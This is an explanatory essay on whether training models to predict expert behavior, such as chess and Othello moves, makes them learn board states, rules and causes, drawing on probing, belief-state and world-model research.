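# Whether predicting expert behavior at scale forces a model to learn its underlying causes

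## Predicting experts, and what "underlying causes" can mean

Many AI systems learn by predicting what people do next. They train on records of behavior, such as written text, the moves of a game or the turns of a taxi driver, and training adjusts the system until it gives high probability to what came next in the record. A system that predicts experts well can often do a fair part of what they do. It is harder to tell whether the system has learned the situation the experts faced, the rules they worked under and the reasoning behind their choices, or a large number of patterns that mostly give the same answers.

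In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network called Allie on 91 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. The players ranged from beginners to masters. Allie received only the two players' ratings and a list of moves, each written as the square a piece left and the square it reached, with no board or rules. On games outside its training data, its top-ranked move was legal in 100.0% of positions and matched the human's move in 55.7%.

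Allie started from the parameters of GPT-2, a language model trained on web pages, so it could have learned a little chess from those pages. That probably doesn't matter much, because game records alone are enough to train a network to play legal chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, started a smaller network from random parameters and trained it on 16 million games written out character by character, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. The open question is what the network has to contain to do this, and whether any of it amounts to knowing why the players moved as they did.

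### From predicting moves to playing them

Both networks learned by next-step prediction. The model reads a sequence up to some point and assigns a probability to every item that might come next. For Allie that is one of 1,968 possible moves; for a language model it is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Training then compares the probabilities with what happened. The penalty is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item that actually came next, or −log p(mᵢ | m₁, …, mᵢ₋₁) for the i-th move of a game. With logarithms to base 2, a move at probability 1/2 costs 1, a move at 1/4 costs 2, and a move at 1/100 costs about 6.6. Training adds these penalties up over every move of every game and tries to make the total small. (Allie's full objective has two more terms, for the player's thinking time and for the result of the game.)

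The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that players of a certain rating, in a certain position, take a pawn 70% of the time and castle the other 30%. A model that predicts 70/30 has an average penalty of 0.88 per move, while one that predicts 99/1 has an average penalty of about 2.0. The best prediction therefore matches what players do, even when they play badly. If nine players in ten fall into a trap, the ideal predictor gives that mistake a probability of 90%.

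Allie and Karvonen's model are both transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer turns each item of the sequence into a list of numbers, updates those numbers through many layers by mixing in information from earlier items, and computes its probabilities from the last layer. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Training adjusts the network's parameters, 355 million in Allie, to lower the loss. The loss has no term for a board or a plan, so if something like a board forms in the activations, it forms because it helped with the predictions.

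Such a predictor is easy to turn into a player. Someone feeds it the moves so far, draws a move at random according to its predicted probabilities, plays it, adds that move and the opponent's reply to the list, and repeats. They can also take the most probable move each time instead of drawing one. Both methods are imitation, which means choosing the action a model predicts an expert would take. The technical literature calls this behavior cloning.

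Zhang and colleagues had the sampling version of Allie play on Lichess, set to its opponent's rating. It was roughly an even match for players rated below 2100, but scored only 11.1% against players above 2400. They saw it blunder pieces in ways that strong players do not. A player makes dozens of moves in a chess game, and one bad move can lose it, so a model can predict masters' moves very well and still lose to them.

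### Four things a model might have learned

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In chess, "reality" could mean any of four things, and a model could learn some of them without learning the others.

One is the state, meaning everything about the present situation that matters for what can happen next. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) points out that in chess this includes not only the positions of the pieces but also whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, whether a pawn can capture en passant, and whether the position has occurred before. A person who has never played chess could keep track of nearly all the pieces by moving them where the game record says, without knowing that a bishop may not move like a rook.

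That person doesn't know the rules by which the state changes, meaning which moves a position allows and what each move does to it. A blindfolded player who has lost track of the game knows the rules but not the position. A world model is an internal representation of both the states and how actions change them, though researchers often use the term when they have only found the state. Having both is far from enough to play well. A program that picks legal moves at random needs the position and the rules to run, and it plays very badly.

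"Cause" also has a stricter meaning, which concerns what happens when someone intervenes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the interventionist account from the philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some change made to X from outside would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. Two things can go together without either causing the other. On a street where people put out their trash cans the night before collection, a visitor who sees cans at the curb can almost always correctly predict a garbage truck in the morning. If the visitor drags the cans out on some other night, no truck comes, because the cans and the truck both follow the collection calendar. In the usual notation, P(truck | cans out) is high, while P(truck | do(cans out)) is no higher than P(truck). A record of ordinary weeks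 gives only the first of these probabilities.

Records of chess games can mislead in the same way. Strong players seldom give up the queen unless they have seen what they get for it, so in their games a queen sacrifice is often a good sign for the player who makes it. Players forced to give up their queens at random moments would mostly lose. A model could in principle work this out from the position and the rules by following the moves forward, but not from knowing only what tends to follow what in expert games.

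The remaining causes are in the experts themselves. The position does not determine what a player was trying to do or the thinking that led to the move. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) built a predictor of human moves that receives the board directly. Adding the last 20 moves raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.38. Kumar S takes the clock result to mean that time pressure influences which moves people choose. It very likely does, but the result is only observational. A player may be short of time because the game has been difficult or because the player is tired, and either could lead to the same mistakes with plenty of time left. Even the best of the models that Monroe and colleagues trained, which receives the current position and the seven before it, fails to predict the human's move about 43% of the time. No model could avoid all of those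 errors, since the same player might choose differently on another day.

A model can also predict a move correctly without representing the player's reason for it. Two players may make the same rook move, one to defend a pawn and the other to prepare an attack. A model can give that move a 95% probability in both games without distinguishing the two reasons internally. The difference affects the log loss only if it shows up in later moves. Conversely, a model might learn that low-rated players like to go for an early checkmate, which is a fact about their goals, while tracking the pieces rather badly.

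### Heuristics and distribution shift

A model can also predict a lot without any of the four. A heuristic is a rule that gives the right prediction in common cases without following the process that produced the data. In chess, "after a capture, expect a capture back on the same square" is a useful heuristic that needs almost no information about the rest of the board. It fails when the piece that would recapture is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose its own king. Memorization also works early in a game, because games begin in a limited number of ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded the first five moves of each game from their accuracy figures.

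On ordinary games, the recapture rule and a real calculation usually agree, so the loss does little to favor one over the other. They disagree more often under distribution shift, when a model is used in situations that differ from those it was trained on. This shift is easy to produce in chess because expert games cover only a narrow part of what the rules permit, and randomly chosen legal moves soon lead outside it.

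On random games, Allie's first choice was still legal 99.9% of the time, falling to 96.6% when the king was in check and few moves were available. Playing strength seems more fragile. Karvonen's model won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. The comparison is loose because the models and measures differ, but it suggests that a model can still make legal moves in positions reached by random play, even if it plays much worse there.

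Karvonen's model may have had more than heuristics for playing well. Twenty random moves look like the work of very weak players, so a good predictor should expect more weak play after them, a possibility Karvonen raises. Millière and Buckner make the general point that performance can differ from competence, since a system can pass a test without the ability it was designed to measure, or fail despite having that ability.

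### Why current language models are poor evidence about prediction alone

Allie and Karvonen's model were trained only by prediction. Developers of the leading language models start with prediction and then add other training. The first stage, pretraining, is next-step prediction on a very large body of text, and it produces a base model, which only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later training, gives the example of a base model that is asked about the capital of France and continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz page would.

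Reinforcement learning comes after that, usually with some fine-tuning on worked examples in between. The model attempts tasks, a scorer rates the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The scorer can be a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. So a current model's success on a hard problem does not show what prediction alone taught it.

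How much each stage contributes is disputed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models with downloadable parameters. With the base model's prediction quality held fixed, their capability still rose about 52% as fast as the overall trend for the best such models (95% interval, 35% to 75%). But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various methods of building AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

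A chess experiment suggests how both views could be right. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise. Pretraining loss predicted how good the final model would be, which fits Pachocki's view. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves to which the fine-tuned model had given almost no probability, and it reinforced some wrong ones. Someone who tested only the final model could therefore mistake the effects of reinforcement learning for those of prediction.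 Models trained only to predict are much better evidence of what prediction teaches, even though they are less impressive.

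## The argument that good prediction requires a model of the causes

In the 2023 interview, Patel suggested that next-step prediction might only ever match the people whose words a model learns from. Sutskever disagreed, and the reply is the best-known version of the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's log loss falls when it gives more probability to what actually came next.
2. What comes next depends on whatever produced the record. For human behavior, that includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and their particular ways of doing things.
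3. To compress the statistics of such a record, a model has to capture what it is about the world that creates them.
4. A model that predicts well enough therefore understands the reality behind the record, including the people in it.
5. It can then extrapolate to people who are not in the record, such as someone with far more insight than any of the writers.

The argument depends mostly on compression, and chess shows why it is plausible. A model could store which bishop moves have followed each of millions of positions. The rule that a bishop moves diagonally until something blocks it replaces most of that list and also covers positions that never came up. But predicting "well enough" has no defined threshold, and a model may find other ways to predict fairly well. Sutskever also expected the extrapolation to work to a decent degree but not indefinitely.

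In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting a person can be harder than being that person. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as 8633, 89, 97. Whoever wrote that line could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the next numbers. Similarly, a model has to predict the results section of a scientific paper without running the experiment, as the researchers did. A model also gets a fixed number of computing steps per token, even for text that someone may have spent days revising.

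Yudkowsky uses "imitator" to mean a system that only has to produce something a person might have written. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but predicting which one a particular stranger will make up next is extremely hard. Similarly, an actress can correctly guess which mistakes a character will make without being prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if predictive models ended up thinking as humans do. So even if prediction teaches a model a great deal about an expert's reasoning, the model may arrive at the expert's move in a quite different way.

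Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models will not factor large numbers, and commenters on the post focused on this concession. They objected that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss that a system of limited size will reach. Defenders answered that the post was only about the incentive to predict better, which continues past human ability. That narrower claim seems right, but it concerns the training objective, and a network can fall far short of its objective.

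In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but probably has a less successful career than a gifted student who practices for 100. He added that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. When a model makes a mistake, the reason may be that the pretraining data happened to give that case little support. These remarks don't refute the 2023 argument, because the models had also gone through reinforcement learning and the comparison of the two students is mostly about that stage. But they do suggest that predicting "well enough" is a demanding standard.

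### The objection that text is only form

Three years before that interview, Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, and intents are about things outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it fails because it has never been able to connect the word "stick" to any stick.

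Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to a version of GPT-2, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do far better. That counts against the expectation that text-trained systems would fail such tests, but it doesn't settle whether text alone is enough in principle, since developers now also train models on images and human feedback. Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text makes no difference. They say a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, would have no way to learn how to run a program.

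In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested something close to this with programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid using five commands. Each of the 500,000 training texts showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program, but never the grids in between. A transformer trained to predict the next token in these texts wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new before-and-after examples. Jin and Rinard then trained probes, small classifiers that read facts from the network's activations, to find the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle blocked it after each command. The best probe scored 82.3% on the three combined. Probes trained on altered meanings for the commands did worse, which suggests that the information was already in the activations and the probe was not computing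 it from a list of commands.

The texts did contain inputs and outputs, and Bender and Koller had already accepted that test cases in code provide partial grounding. But they thought developers would have to equip a learner to recognize such cases, and Jin and Rinard used an ordinary transformer with nothing added for that purpose.

In a more theoretical reply, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that a perfect predictor's probabilities reveal which sentences entail which others, if writers follow certain principles of good communication, such as avoiding redundancy. Such writers seldom add a sentence that already follows from what they have said. When *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tried a similar test on real language models, it detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite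 direction from the one the theory predicted. The models had picked up something about meaning, but real writers probably repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumes.

Text may also carry much of the structure of the things it describes. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a simple linear transformation can map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of what the words name. Text alone can't supply this transformation, because it links words to pictures, but the transformation is small compared with the representations it connects.

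A more precise version of the objection is about what the record leaves out. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for its context, and split the uncertainty that remains once someone has read the utterance:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is ambiguity that remains even in context, and the second is ambiguity that only context can resolve. Together they limit how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it has trained on. For instance, Mandarin speakers can leave out the "you" and ask "have chewing gum?" On about 905,000 subtitle lines, a fifth of which had dropped the pronoun, the calculated maximum accuracy for identifying the pronoun was about 93%. A simple rule that read off the pronoun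 when it was present and guessed "I" otherwise scored 85%, and classifiers trained on language models' activations did not do much better.

How much a model can learn about the causes of expert behavior depends on what the record includes. A list of chess moves determines the position completely, so a model can recover the position without ever having seen a board. But a list of a taxi driver's turns leaves out the traffic jam the driver was avoiding. A model might learn how often drivers turn off at a certain corner, but not that this particular driver saw brake lights ahead.

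### What the log loss requires

The compression argument becomes exact if "predicts well enough" means "predicts perfectly". Let h be the history so far, p(a | h) the true probability that the expert does a next, and q(a | h) the probability that the model gives it. The expected log loss after h splits into two parts:

−Σ p(a | h) log q(a | h) = −Σ p(a | h) log p(a | h) + Σ p(a | h) log [p(a | h) / q(a | h)]

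The sums run over all possible actions a. The first term on the right is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the same history and knows the true probabilities. No model can reduce it. The second term is the divergence D(h), which is zero if the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. In the earlier example of players who take a pawn 70% of the time, the 99/1 prediction had an average loss of about 2.0 bits, of which 0.88 was entropy and 1.12 was divergence.

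Training averages over histories, and each one counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

average loss = average entropy + Σ P(h) D(h)

The loss therefore reaches its minimum only if the model assigns the right probabilities to the expert's next action after every history that occurs. To do that, it must distinguish between any two histories after which those probabilities differ.

Predicting several steps ahead can require a model to track differences that don't affect the next step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats a three-step pattern of a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the pattern and sees "01" can work out that the random digit is next. After "10", the next digit could be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The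 next digit is therefore 50/50 in both cases. But if it turns out to be a 0, the digit after it is certain to be 0 if the observer first saw "01", and 1 if the observer first saw "10". A model that treated "01" and "10" as the same would predict the next digit just as well, but would do worse on the one after it.

Histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future form a predictive state. The literature calls this a "causal state", although it doesn't have to describe a cause of anything. The histories "01" and "10" belong to different predictive states. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) distinguishes information sufficient for the next token from information sufficient for the whole future. Features of the past that don't change the next token's probabilities don't affect the loss for that token.

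A recurrent network carries a running summary forward and cannot recover anything the summary leaves out, so to predict perfectly it must keep all predictive states distinct in that summary. A transformer can reread the whole sequence at each step, so Shai and colleagues treat the corresponding claim about transformers as a hypothesis. An imperfect predictor of either kind can merge some predictive states, which slightly raises its loss.

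### Beliefs about hidden states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on artificial sources small enough for them to calculate the ideal predictions. A source has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a symbol and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the symbols. The best such an observer can do is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol by Bayes' rule:

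new belief = (old belief × T) / (sum of its entries)

For the observed symbol, T lists the probability that the source emits that symbol and moves from one hidden state to another, for every pair of states. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for future symbols, so an observer who tracks the belief also tracks the predictive state.

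One of the sources, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about its current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that all possible histories lead to form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The prediction was that a transformer trained only on Mess3's symbols should contain this fractal somewhere in its activations.

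The fractal did appear when the researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the network's last layer for every possible input and used linear regression to map them to the correct beliefs. They also checked that the regression had not created the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data, the regression still worked on the other 80%. The fractal also became sharper during training, as the loss fell toward its minimum.

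A second source emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the two differ. It leads to 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. The beliefs were absent from the last layer, but the regression recovered them from all the layers together. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), and much less closely those between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that affect only later digits, as the theory suggests.

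These results came from sources with three to five hidden states, and the researchers did not check whether the network uses the beliefs it contains. A network can also predict perfectly without storing the beliefs in this form. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-digit source perfectly, even though linear regression cannot find the beliefs in it.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network uses the beliefs it represents, in a setting a little closer to a game. They had two artificial agents, each with a hidden memory, respond to each other, and trained transformers on the joint record. A linear probe could read separate beliefs about each agent from the activations almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). They then edited the activations to replace the belief about one agent with the belief from a different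 sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. The edits did not work as well for every pair of agents they tried, and these agents are far simpler than any human expert. Still, the result is fairly direct evidence that training on next-step prediction can produce separate models of the agents, and that the network uses these models to predict.

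### Different causes behind the same predictions

Shai and colleagues suggest that in games like chess and Othello the predictive states are the board positions, since a position determines the probabilities of all future moves. This is only approximately true of human games, because earlier moves also give evidence about who is playing. That may be part of why Kumar S's predictor was more accurate when it used earlier moves.

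One predictive state can cover different chess positions. Suppose that masters always resign at once when they have only a king left, whether the opponent has a queen or a rook. The game record ends in both cases, so both kinds of position belong to the same predictive state, "about to resign". A model can predict these games perfectly without representing which piece the opponent has or how to deliver checkmate with it. The piece starts to matter when a beginner plays on instead of resigning. In general, next-step prediction gives a model no reason to distinguish situations in which the expert always acts the same way, both now and later.

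Different mechanisms can also produce the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many arrangements of hidden states produce exactly the same symbols with the same frequencies. At best, one can expect a network to find a minimal version, which need not resemble the actual source. Similarly, Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any two parallel streams of data, whatever produced them, fit some pair of agents that respond to each other. One could describe daily temperature and rainfall that way, so a record that looks like the work of two agents does not show that two agents produced it.

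Prediction can teach only so much about causes in the interventionist sense, because different causal explanations can fit the same record. A record of ordinary weeks fits the explanation that the garbage truck follows a collection calendar, but it fits equally well the explanation that putting out the trash cans causes the truck to come. The same limit applies to reasoning. A player who calculates and a player who has memorized the same answers leave identical records until someone gives them a position that is not on the memorized list.

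### Legal moves without a board

The rules of a game look like a better case for the argument, and Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved a result in its favor in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for which steps are legal in each state and where each step leads. A model recovers such a world if, after any legal sequence, it can generate all the legal continuations and no others. They show that a model does this if and only if, after every legal sequence, it gives positive probability to all the legal next steps and to no others. A continuation is legal when each of its steps is legal, so a model that gets every next step right also gets longer continuations right.

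The condition is strict, and training on expert data may not even bring a model closer to meeting it. It applies to every legal sequence, including those no expert would play, and requires a positive probability for every legal step. If masters never make a certain legal but terrible move, the ideal predictor of masters gives it a probability of zero, as though it were illegal. Random data don't have this problem, because every legal step eventually appears.

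A model can also make nearly perfect predictions without tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues show this with a stacking game based on Connect Four, in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state is just the number of disks in each column. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the disks and gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes only legal guesses in about 99.3% of states. Each column can have 1,001 heights, from 0 to 1,000, and only one of them is full, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷.

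Checking one move at a time would therefore give a nearly perfect score to a model that doesn't represent the board. Two boards with fewer than 10 disks in every column allow the same moves for the next 990 turns, and only a longer sequence can distinguish them. So Vafa and colleagues compare whole continuations, looking for the shortest ones that are legal from one state and illegal from another. The 1/7 model identifies none of them. Transformers trained on taxi routes and Othello games also did much worse on such tests than their almost perfect record of legal moves would suggest.

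### How much a rare mistake costs

The loss formula shows why a model can get away with this. Suppose that a heuristic is exactly right in 99% of situations. In the other 1%, the expert chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the heuristic has them the wrong way round. The divergence in those situations is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

(A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The error is large, but it has only 1% of the weight in the average, so it adds about 0.018 nats per step.

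A small error in common situations can add more to the average divergence than errors in rare ones. If the expert chooses A 70% of the time in the other 99% of situations and a model predicts 60%, the divergence there is only about 0.022 nats, but nearly all of it is added to the average because these situations are so common. A network with limited capacity would therefore reduce its average divergence more by correcting this ten-point error than by learning what the expert does in the rare situations, even if those are the ones that require expertise.

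Scale makes rare situations easier to learn. In a billion recorded moves, a situation that comes up 1% of the time occurs ten million times, which is plenty to learn from. Once a large network has corrected its common errors, the rare ones also make up more of those that remain. This is probably the best reason to expect bigger models trained on more data to rely less on heuristics.

Errors in situations that never occur add nothing to the log loss, because P(h) is zero there. The model's predictions in those situations depend on the network's design, on how training adjusts the parameters, and on whether the rule it learned elsewhere carries over. The rule for how bishops move would carry over, but a list of bishop moves seen in past games would not. If both predict the recorded games equally well, they have the same log loss, so the loss alone cannot determine which of them a network learns.

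## Board positions inside models trained on game moves

Researchers have therefore looked inside the networks, and the game they have studied most is Othello. Its rules are simple, but it is hard to work out the board position from a list of moves.

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the center, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the player's own color. The player then flips every trapped disc. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player whose color shows on more discs wins.

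Suppose Black opens at C5. The white disc on D5 is now between black discs on C5 and E5, so Black flips it. If White answers at C6, D5 is on the diagonal between white discs on C6 and E4, so White flips it back. If White answers at C4 instead, White flips D4, and D5 stays black. The game record is "C5, C6" in the first case and "C5, C4" in the second. D5 can't appear in any game record because it has a disc on it from the start.

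A list of moves shows which squares are full, since discs stay on the board, but it doesn't show each disc's current color. To find the colors, a reader has to replay every flip.

### Training on expert games and on random ones

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello games. It had eight layers with 512 activations each, and its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. Its parameters started out random, so it had no built-in information that C4 is next to C5. They trained one version on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games between people and held back the rest for testing. They trained another on 20 million games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones.

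The researchers then gave each version the beginnings of new games and checked whether its top-ranked next move was legal. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the championship version 5.17%, and an untrained network 93.29%. Memorization can't explain the low error rates. Black has four possible opening moves, one of which is C5. Another network, trained on 20 million random games that never began with C5, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it had not seen.

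The two error rates seem to show that random play teaches the rules better than expert play does. But the random training set was almost 180 times as large. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) retrained seven language models on different amounts of both kinds of data. The error rates for GPT-2, starting from random parameters, were:

| Training games | Championship | Random |
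|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| about 113,000 (all championship games) | 5.6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| about 24 million (all random games) | – | under 0.1% |

When trained on 20,000 games each, all seven models made fewer illegal moves if the games came from championships. This is probably because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of game it had trained on, and experts often reach similar positions.

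With enough random games, all seven models had error rates below 0.1%. With all the championship games, error rates ranged from 3.3% to 13.7%, and were often higher when training started from a model that had already learned language. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 3% and 6% after training on all the random games, and to between 22% and 37% after training on all the championship games.

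### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT's activations contained the board by training a probe for each square. The probe took the activations from one layer, partway through a game, and classified the square as black, white or empty. Li and colleagues began with linear probes, which compute a score for each answer as a weighted sum of the activations and pick the answer with the highest score.

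These probes did badly. On the version trained on random games, the best got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for a probe on an untrained network. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The researchers then tried nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer that can combine activations before computing the scores. The error fell to 1.7% on the version trained on random games and to 9.4% on the championship version.

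A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, however, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe, rather than Othello-GPT, may have computed the board. Li and colleagues partly answered this objection by testing the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves. The probe still got about 25% of squares wrong. Training must therefore have made the board easier to compute from the activations, though Othello-GPT could have computed less than the full board.

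*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labeled each square by whether its disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"), or whether the square was empty. With these labels, a linear probe on the same network trained on random games classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with no more than 75.0% when the discs were labeled black and white.

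The labels matter because Othello's rules are the same for both players. To predict a legal move, the network has to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, whatever their color. Black normally moves on odd turns and White on even ones, so a disc is white if it is "mine" on an even turn or "theirs" on an odd turn. A weighted sum cannot express this, because any weight on "mine" favors the right color on half of the turns and the wrong one on the rest. A nonlinear probe can combine the disc's owner with the turn, which explains why it succeeded where the linear one had failed. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that collect information only from every second move, and so from only one player's moves.

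The network seems to hold only one linear copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed from the activations everything that a 99.4% accurate linear probe relied on, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33%, no better than guessing among three answers. If there were a second linear copy, the new probe should have scored higher.

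### What a probe score proves

Much of any such score is easy to get. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how much by training classifiers to guess the state of each square from simple facts about the record of a random game, without access to Othello-GPT.

Always answering "empty" was right 46% of the time. Classifiers given the square's position and the number of moves so far were right 62% of the time, and adding which squares the players had used in the last few moves raised this to 66%. Accuracy reached 80% when the classifiers were also given whether anyone had played on the square, which player it was and how long ago. These facts describe the board as it would look if nobody ever flipped a disc, so Garg treats 80% as a floor that a probe must beat before its score counts as evidence about flips.

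The floor is high mainly because the record shows which squares are empty, and these make up 46% of the total. The classifiers were right on only 64% of the occupied squares, so their overall accuracy was 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or about 0.81.

Garg then asks how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

share recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The 1 stands for perfect accuracy, which is possible in Othello because the moves fully determine the board. The linear black/white probe scored 74%, below the floor, so by this measure it provides no evidence about flips. The linear mine/theirs probe scored about 99%, recovering 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. Even if all its mistakes were on occupied squares, it got about 97% of those squares right, compared with 65% for the floor. It is hard to see how the probe could do this unless the network had computed most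 of the flips.

Garg's nonlinear black/white probe scored 89% and recovered only 45% of the gap. These figures may understate the original result, because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions. Li and colleagues' probe scored 98.3%, which would recover about nine-tenths of the gap by the same formula.

The floor also depends on what counts as a simple fact. No player can flip a disc in a corner, for instance, because nothing lies beyond it. A classifier that used many such facts would have a higher floor, as Garg acknowledges, and every probe would then recover less. Garg tested only the network trained on random games. The championship version's best score, 90.6%, is harder to interpret because expert games would have a different floor.

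Instead of using probes, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's last-layer activations into another's for the same games, then measured how similar the results were. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider much stronger evidence than probe scores. That seems too generous, because they compared the models with each other and not with the true board, and two models could agree because both tracked something simple, such as which squares were full. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and between 15% and 38% of their moves were still illegal. The examples they plotted are more suggestive, because the square with the representation most similar to a given square's was its neighbor on the board, even though the training data doesn't specify which squares are neighbors.

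### Changing the board inside the model

A network can also encode the board position without using it to predict moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello models with one to eight layers. A linear probe could read most of the board even from the one-layer model, which played legal moves about 95% of the time. But when the researchers edited that model's activations to represent a different board, its predictions did not change to match.

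Li and colleagues had used the same kind of test, an activation edit, on the full Othello-GPT. They took a game in progress and chose one disc to flip, say from white to black. They left the list of moves alone and changed only the activations, in small steps, until the probe read the disc as black. Each step was

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x stands for the activations, L is the probe's loss when the correct answer is the edited board, and α sets the size of the step. The network then finished its computation from the changed activations. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal ones it included and the legal ones it left out.

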